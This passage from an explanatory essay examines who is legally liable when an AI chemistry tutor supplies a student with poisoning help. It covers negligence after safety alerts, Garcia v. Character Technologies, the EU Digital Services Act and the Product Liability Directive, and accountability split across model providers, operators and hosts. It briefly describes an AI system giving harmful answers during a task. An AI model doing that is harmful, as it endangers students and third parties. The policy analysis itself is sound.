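After an alert, the operator knows of the danger, or there is at least evidence that it should have known. American courts generally don't require people to rescue a stranger, even one they know is in danger. Section 314 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, states this rule. But the later *Restatement (Third)* lists exceptions for special relationships, including that between a school and its students. The tutoring company is also more than a bystander if its own application supplied the dangerous answer.

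In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable care. Before any alert, the tutoring company could argue that nobody expected a chemistry tutor to help with a poisoning. An alert with the student's code would make that argument much weaker, and the case would then depend on what the company did next. A record showing that an employee read the conversation the same day, called the teacher and paused the account would help the company's defense, while an alert left unread for three weeks would help the student's victims. An alert with no category or user code would weaken the company's argument less than one with the student's code.

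What a supplier knew can also affect whether it is liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue negligence and product-liability claims against the maker of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge also refused to dismiss her claims against Google, which she accused of supplying technology to Character Technologies and aiding it. The companies later agreed to settle, so the case didn't establish how much a supplier must know before it is liable.

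In Europe, the Digital Services Act continues the older protection for companies that unknowingly host illegal material. Once a company knows about the material, it must act quickly to stay protected. It must also promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves these liability rules unchanged. The rules fit photographs and files that students upload fairly well. They fit the tutor's answers less well, because a model writes them and the company isn't just storing what a user supplied.

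These rules may tempt an operator to avoid receiving alerts. Cambridge researchers who studied AI services in 2020 worried that providers had the same incentive. But an operator that refuses to set up a free webhook takes a risk, because negligence also depends on what a reasonable company would have found out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company that deliberately avoided learning a fact as if it had known it. A court might not extend that reasoning to safety alerts, but a jury is unlikely to sympathize with a company that turned them off.

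### Should responsibility follow control?

Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that rules written for a single responsible company work badly when several companies produce a result together. Each company has only partial control and can't see past a certain point in the chain, which they call its accountability horizon. They warn that this makes it difficult to assign responsibility, especially when a few large providers set the terms on which everyone else builds.

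If the student's gas injured someone, OpenAI could point to the agreement that makes the tutoring company responsible for its users. The tutoring company could reply that OpenAI had flagged the questions without telling it. If AWS hosted the model, it could say it had emailed the address on the account. All three statements might be true, and the injured person would still have to work out whom to sue. California's AB 316 prevents companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it lets them present evidence that another company was at fault.

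A duty to act has to come with a duty on someone else to warn. The usual proposal is to give each duty to whoever controls the relevant step. OpenAI would be responsible for detecting patterns across its customers, and the tutoring company for identifying the student and deciding what to do. This assigns the work to those who can do it, but it fails if the tutoring company never gets the information it needs.

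Companies can also give up control, as OpenAI does when it grants zero data retention (ZDR) and an operator does when it sends no safety identifiers. If a company's duties depended only on the control it had, both could reduce their duties by seeing less. A better rule would also count the control a company could reasonably have kept. It would have to allow for legitimate privacy, since a hospital has good reasons to stop OpenAI's staff from reading its patients' records.

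Another approach is to let the injured person claim from any of the companies at fault and leave the companies to divide the cost. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for defective products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If both the model and the tutoring application were defective, an injured student could claim full compensation from either company. The student would avoid the argument over which company was responsible, but this may not change who finally pays. OpenAI could use its indemnity clause to pass the bill back to the tutoring company, which would then have less money for the staff who read the alerts.

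A legal duty to warn would be easiest to justify where the platform has already acted against a user. If OpenAI is confident enough in a flag to block a student's identifier, it should also tell the tutoring company the category of harm and the times of the requests. A duty to pass on every flag would send operators too many false alarms. The law could make an exception for operators that the platform reasonably suspects of taking part in the misuse, which would cover cases like the fake dating apps.
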